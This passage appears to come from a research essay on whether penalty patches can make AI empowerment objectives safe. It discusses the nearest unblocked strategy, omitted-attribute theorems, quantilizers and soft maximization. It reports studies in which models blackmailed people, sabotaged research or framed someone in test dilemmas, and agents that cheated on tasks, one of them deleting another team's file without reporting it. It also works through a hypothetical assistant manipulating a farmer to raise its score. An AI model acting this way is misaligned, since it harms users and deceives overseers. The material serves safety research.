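Each answer starts with ten points and loses some for each fault. In the test of helping students, for example, it loses seven for giving the complete solution and four for asking no guiding questions. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on respecting unusual values, at 25 percent. On keeping social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 percent, while Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 percent. All the tested models have since been replaced, but the drop suggests that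 support for users' control does not automatically improve as models become more capable.

Sturgeon and colleagues compared the language model's marking with the judgements of 468 people, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58. Individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, so people differ considerably about which answers support a user's agency. Some of the criteria are also debatable, since an experienced user may prefer an assistant to make a reasonable assumption rather than ask a question.

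The test of helping students comes closest to measuring usable control. Sturgeon and colleagues connect it with empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues define it, because learning helps people shape their future. But the students are imaginary, and nobody checks whether a real student could solve the next problem alone. An assistant trained on the scores could learn to ask questions that look educational but teach nothing. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to use the scores as a target, and suggest randomized trials to find out how the behaviours affect people.

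Such a trial could measure usable control by giving people random goals and counting how many they reach. Suppose an experimenter asks residents to produce each of the eight lighting scenes with one press. A resident who knows the whole panel gets all eight. One who knows two buttons and guesses the rest gets three on average, and one whose panel has six dead buttons expects to get eight but gets two. Repeating the test without the assistant would show how much of the residents' success depended on it. The Lunar Lander study did part of this by recording both successful landings and how much control the players felt they had.

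Even this test would miss some of the control people actually have, because people do not try buttons they have never heard of. To count those, someone has to press every button or inspect the wiring. That is easy for a panel of eight buttons, but nobody has a complete list of what a person could do through an assistant connected to their work, money and friends.

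## Whether adding penalties can close the gaps

Many of the repairs so far add a penalty term or a rule after someone notices a way to score well without helping. For example, Harms's similarity factor penalizes changes to the principal's values, and Heitzig and Potham's belief penalty penalizes lies about how other people behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI safety, has argued that a series of such patches is unlikely to make a bad objective safe.

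### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky's argument appears in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. Suppose an optimizer ranks plan X highest and the designers add a penalty that rules X out. The optimizer may well choose X′ next, the plan most like X that the penalty doesn't cover, because whatever made X score well probably makes X′ score well too.

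The entry imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish, because it knows of nothing more effective. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, and the programmers add a 100-point penalty for that. The AI then plans to use cocaine, then a new drug that is on nobody's list, then to pay humans to administer heroin, then to advertise it. The programmers patch each plan in turn, after which the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish and all seems well. It thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates only when it is too capable for the programmers to change. A penalty of a million points would have worked no better than 100, because each new plan avoids the penalty.

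The argument has three premises: the AI searches widely, its score still favours the bad region, and the prohibition is narrower than the designer intended. Patching can work if any of them is false.

If an AI searches only a narrow set of plans, the set may contain no close substitute for a forbidden one. In noughts and crosses, for example, no other square plays the same role as the centre, and anyone can confirm this by checking all nine. Arbital therefore recommends limiting an AI to approved kinds of plan instead of adding to a list of forbidden ones. An assistant limited like this could not help in ways nobody had thought of.

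If the score matches what people want, the highest-scoring plan left after a ban is still a good one. A chess program searches a huge number of moves, but nobody has to forbid the bad ones individually because the rules define a win exactly. Farquhar and colleagues try to correct the score for one kind of behaviour by removing the credit for results that come from changing someone's preferences.

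A prohibition as broad as the designer's intention would also work, but is hard to write. Arbital compares the problem to defining the word "poisonous", which is simple for people to use but covers a very complicated set of molecules. To fully understand "do this, but not in a harmful way", an AI would need a nearly complete account of what people value, and designers who could supply that account could use it as the objective instead.

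A reader named Paul agreed with the reasoning but doubted that anyone sensible would build a system to maximize a crude goal minus an improvised penalty. Yudkowsky replied that their real disagreement might be about whether advanced AI will maximize anything over a wide range of plans. The warning still seems useful for empowerment research, because several proposals in that field combine a simple measure of power with a correction for a known fault.

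### Patching an empowerment objective

The farmer from an earlier section could reach five goals on his farm and 40 in the city, so the assistant gains 3 bits if he moves. Suppose the assistant has four plans.

| Plan | Chance that he moves | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade him to leave | 90% | 2.7 bits |
| Select what he sees | 80% | 2.4 bits |
| Change which options are convenient | 70% | 2.1 bits |
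| Bring two more goals within reach on the farm | 0% | 0.5 bits |

Without any rules, the assistant persuades the farmer to move to the city. If the designer forbids persuasion, it shows him reports of failed harvests and messages from former neighbours who enjoy city life. If the designer forbids that too, it fills in the lease for a city flat so that he only has to sign, and leaves him to renew the farm's loan. It helps him on the farm only when no higher-scoring plan is left, and any plan the designer overlooked would score higher if it had more than about a 16 percent chance of getting him to move.

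Each new ban also comes closer to forbidding the help the assistant is supposed to give. Opening a door or clearing a hallway helps by making an option more convenient, so a ban on changing what is convenient would rule out most useful help. Banning such changes only when they are meant to influence the farmer would require a way to check the assistant's reasons. The similarity factor might detect the persuasion and the selected news, but it would miss the paperwork, which can work even if he loves the farm as much as ever.

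Harms similarly replaced a formula for power that rewarded reading people's body language with one that rewarded causing ruin. Of the repairs he then considered, one left the AI a reason to gather resources, and another left it a reason to destroy whatever people had not ordered.

However, people found these errors by reasoning, not by having an AI optimize the formula, so the errors are weaker evidence than exploits found by an optimizer. An optimizer's exploit shows that the plan is possible with the actions it has and that its search leads there, while a designer's counterexample shows only that the formula would prefer the plan in an imagined situation. Designers can also introduce a new mistake while fixing an old one, which is different from an AI moving to the nearest plan still allowed. But a designer's failure to find errors is poor evidence of safety, since the reward for ruin went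 unnoticed from 2024 to 2025.

### What happens to whatever a measure omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a related result about objectives that leave out some of what matters. In its model, the world has L attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The AI's score depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and the AI keeps raising that score towards its maximum.

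If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the objective includes. The minimum may be tolerable, but a second theorem gives conditions under which it is not. If changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, and an omitted attribute can fall low enough, then optimization eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, whichever J attributes the designer chose.

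The paper illustrates the model with a recommender system that affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. A system scored only on revenue and engagement at first raises the total, which reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5. If it continues, revenue and engagement rise to 7.07, diversity and well-being fall to 0, and the total drops to 14.1. Anyone who checked only early on would have seen the score and utility rise together.

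A penalty for lost diversity would add one attribute to the score, but the theorem would still apply because the score would still omit well-being. Similarly, an empowerment objective could include penalties for lost privacy and lost sleep but still omit friendship. In this model, a list of penalties is safe under unlimited optimization only if it covers everything that matters.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that people always want more of everything, including options, which is not always true. It also assumes that the AI optimizes without limit and that its score never changes. It does not predict how soon the harm begins. It also does not cover the echo screen, because every attribute in the model's score is something people really value.

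Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. If the AI leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain. But the AI must then avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, a person can revise the score at regular intervals. In the worst case this also fails, because the AI might sacrifice a great deal for a tiny gain before the next revision. The person then does best to switch it off at once. But if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, the person can keep directing it to whatever currently matters most and benefit at every step. In the recommender example, the person would stop the AI when all four attributes reached 5. The AI must not interfere with these revisions, so this remedy depends on some corrigibility.

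Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the designer's wishes a safe objective has to contain. They accept that designers can usually patch any particular failure once they know of it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. For a sufficiently capable AI, they prove that the number of bits must be at least

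(1/p) · D.

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable AI could bring about any one specific outcome. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that grows as the required performance rises further above what optimizing an arbitrary goal would achieve. If safety requires a value of 0.5, an arbitrary goal gives about 0.01, and p is one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. Nobody could write penalty terms containing that much information by hand, though a large dataset might contain it. Marklund and colleagues expect the figure to be far higher, since describing a single outcome in full might take terabytes.

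The proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, so an AI that learned heroin is bad would learn nothing about cocaine. Marklund and colleagues also consider an AI that can generalize within groups of similar outcomes, and they still expect the requirement to be prohibitive. The proof also assumes that the reward does not depend on how the particular environment works, but an empowerment score does, so the theorem may not apply directly to empowerment.

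### Searching less hard

One response is to keep the assistant from always choosing the action with the highest score. Heitzig and Potham's assistant chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is roughly the long-term human power, in bits, that it expects after the action. This β applies to the assistant's choices, not to the model of the person. At β = 0 the assistant acts at random, and at very high values it nearly always takes the action with the highest Q.

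With a low β, the assistant takes more actions that reduce people's power even by its own measure. With a high β, it takes more actions that only seem to increase their power, because its model is wrong or its measure is incomplete. Heitzig and Potham choose β to balance these two risks, and consider it almost certain that their measure leaves out some aspects of power.

Suppose the assistant has 1,000 useless actions that score 0 bits, 100 helpful ones that score 3 bits each, and one exploit that scores 10 bits.

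| β | Chance of a helpful action | Chance of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 28% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 99% |

At β = 0.5, the assistant helps about nine times as often as it uses the exploit. But over 100 such decisions, it has a 91 percent chance of using the exploit at least once, which matters if a single use can do permanent harm. Soft maximization also gives little protection against large errors. The echo screen scored 60 bits and the working home 10, so at β = 0.5 an assistant using plain empowerment would favour the screen by about 34 million to one.

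Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimization can still be worthwhile. Under a mild condition, there is always some objective and some degree of optimization that does better than acting without any information, however little information the objective contains. They call this Goldilocks' law. It does not identify the right degree of optimization or guarantee a large benefit. They limit optimization by keeping the AI close to a harmless starting policy, much as developers keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning.

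A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, also starts from behaviour that people already trust, such as what careful human assistants would do. It ranks those actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1 percent, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as before. A disastrous action that human assistants would take once in a million decisions therefore happens at most once in 10,000, however high its score.

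This guarantee holds even if the score is wrong, so it is stronger than any that soft maximization offers. But the risk accumulates, and over 10,000 decisions the limit allows a 63 percent chance of disaster. A quantilizer also offers little protection against bad behaviour that is common among people. If one human assistant in 100 would talk the farmer into leaving, and no other action scores as high, a quantilizer with q at 1 percent will always do the same.

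### A floor instead of a target

Designers could also give empowerment less weight in the objective, but even a small reward can greatly change an agent's behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can stay in a state that is useful only as a means or go on to the state people want. Suppose reaching the real goal earns 100 points but takes about 100 steps each time, an average of 1 point per step. If the designer adds 5 points for every step spent in the useful state, the agent does best to stay there permanently. Having options is also a means to other goals, so even a minor empowerment bonus could have this effect, as when the copilot that Du and colleagues trained hovered instead of landing.

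A floor avoids this problem because the AI gets no credit for raising human power above the minimum. Heitzig and Potham's rule against reducing long-term human power could serve as a floor while the AI pursued some other goal, but they warn that sometimes no action will satisfy it. If a flood is about to destroy a village, people will lose power whatever the assistant does, so the assistant will need another rule, such as keeping the loss as small as possible.

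The right height for the floor is also unclear. In the hub with four open doors, the person has 3.70 bits of empowerment, and their empowerment falls to 0 when they enter a room. An assistant with a floor at the current level would have to keep them out of every room. A floor of 0 bits would let them in, but would also let the assistant lock all the doors.

A floor can also be met with worthless power. Suppose an assistant profits from taking over a person's home controls but must leave the person with at least 10 bits of empowerment. It can install the echo screen to meet the floor, then disconnect the heating, lights and phone. The floor still weakens the incentive to game the measure, because the assistant gains nothing from the screen until the floor would otherwise stop it from taking over more controls. Separate floors for the heating, the phone and the stop button would protect those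 controls, but not any that the designer didn't think to list.

### Axioms and examples

Deriving the measure from axioms can catch some mistakes before anyone builds the system. One reasonable requirement is that making an outcome worse for everyone should never raise the score. Harms's formula fails this requirement because it gives worse ruin a higher score, and checking the formula against the requirement would have revealed the flaw. Heitzig and Potham's axioms rule out a similar error by requiring a person's power to rise whenever any of their capabilities does.

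Axioms restrict how a formula combines its inputs, but the inputs can still be wrong. A goal list padded with goals about distant stars, or with many versions of one easy goal, inflates the score without violating any of Heitzig and Potham's axioms. The axioms also leave the formula for capability open, because Heitzig and Potham found the further axioms that could settle it hard to defend or too complicated.

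Harms prefers to train a model on examples of corrigible behaviour rather than on a formula. This removes an explicit score that the AI could exploit. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues does not cover this approach, because imitation learning is based on actions instead of outcomes. However, Marklund and colleagues point out that imitation has a limitation, since the promise of very capable AI lies largely in doing things that people do not know how to do.

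Examples can also teach the wrong lesson. In Potham and Harms's training material, an AI closes a refrigerator door and tells its principal. It might be protecting the principal's choices or just preventing waste. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of intended values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values, so the examples alone did not determine what they learned.

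### Patches in trained models

Some of the best evidence on whether patches generalize comes from Anthropic. In three tests based on fictional dilemmas, its Claude Sonnet 4 model sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training the model not to do this. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests.

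| Training material | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | 1% |

Training on cases like the test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. They saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had been trained on similar dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

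The advice data led to better audit results, even though it showed users, rather than the AI, facing dilemmas. The quality of the data also mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the misbehaviour rate rose from about 1 to 19 percent.

These results partly support Yudkowsky's argument on Arbital, since a patch aimed at one symptom left related problems in place. The results count against his expectation that no set of examples written by people would cover all the behaviour they want to exclude, because a small amount of well-chosen material improved behaviour in situations very unlike it. This improvement also shows that lessons can carry over between outcomes, contrary to the simplest version of the model that Marklund and colleagues use.

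The misbehaviour may also have had a different cause from the one Yudkowsky describes. Kutasov and colleagues attribute it mostly to gaps in safety training, where the model fell back on patterns from its earlier training, including stories about dangerous AI. Nothing suggests that the model searched for the plan closest to one its developers had forbidden. An assistant trained to maximize an empowerment score would have a stronger incentive to look for such plans.

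Rates of cheating also differ widely between models. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 percent. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

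A nearly 80-fold difference is good evidence that making agents more capable does not have to make them cheat often. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers probably did not get low rates by training on them directly. But the test does not show why some models cheat less, or whether their developers patched particular tricks or made a more general change. It also counts only the cheating that its designers can recognize. Even a rate of 0.8 percent would mean about eight cases in every 1,000 tasks like these.

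Neither study measured how much power people had, and neither trained a model to increase it. They show that training can greatly reduce known kinds of misbehaviour, but not that it would still do so if the same training also rewarded a flawed measure of empowerment. To test this more directly, researchers could train an assistant in a grid that contains the toggle board, penalize it for enabling the switches, and retrain it with a wider choice of actions. If the assistant then found another useless thing for the person to control, and the person reached no more goals than before, that would be an example of the nearest unblocked strategy under an empowerment objective.
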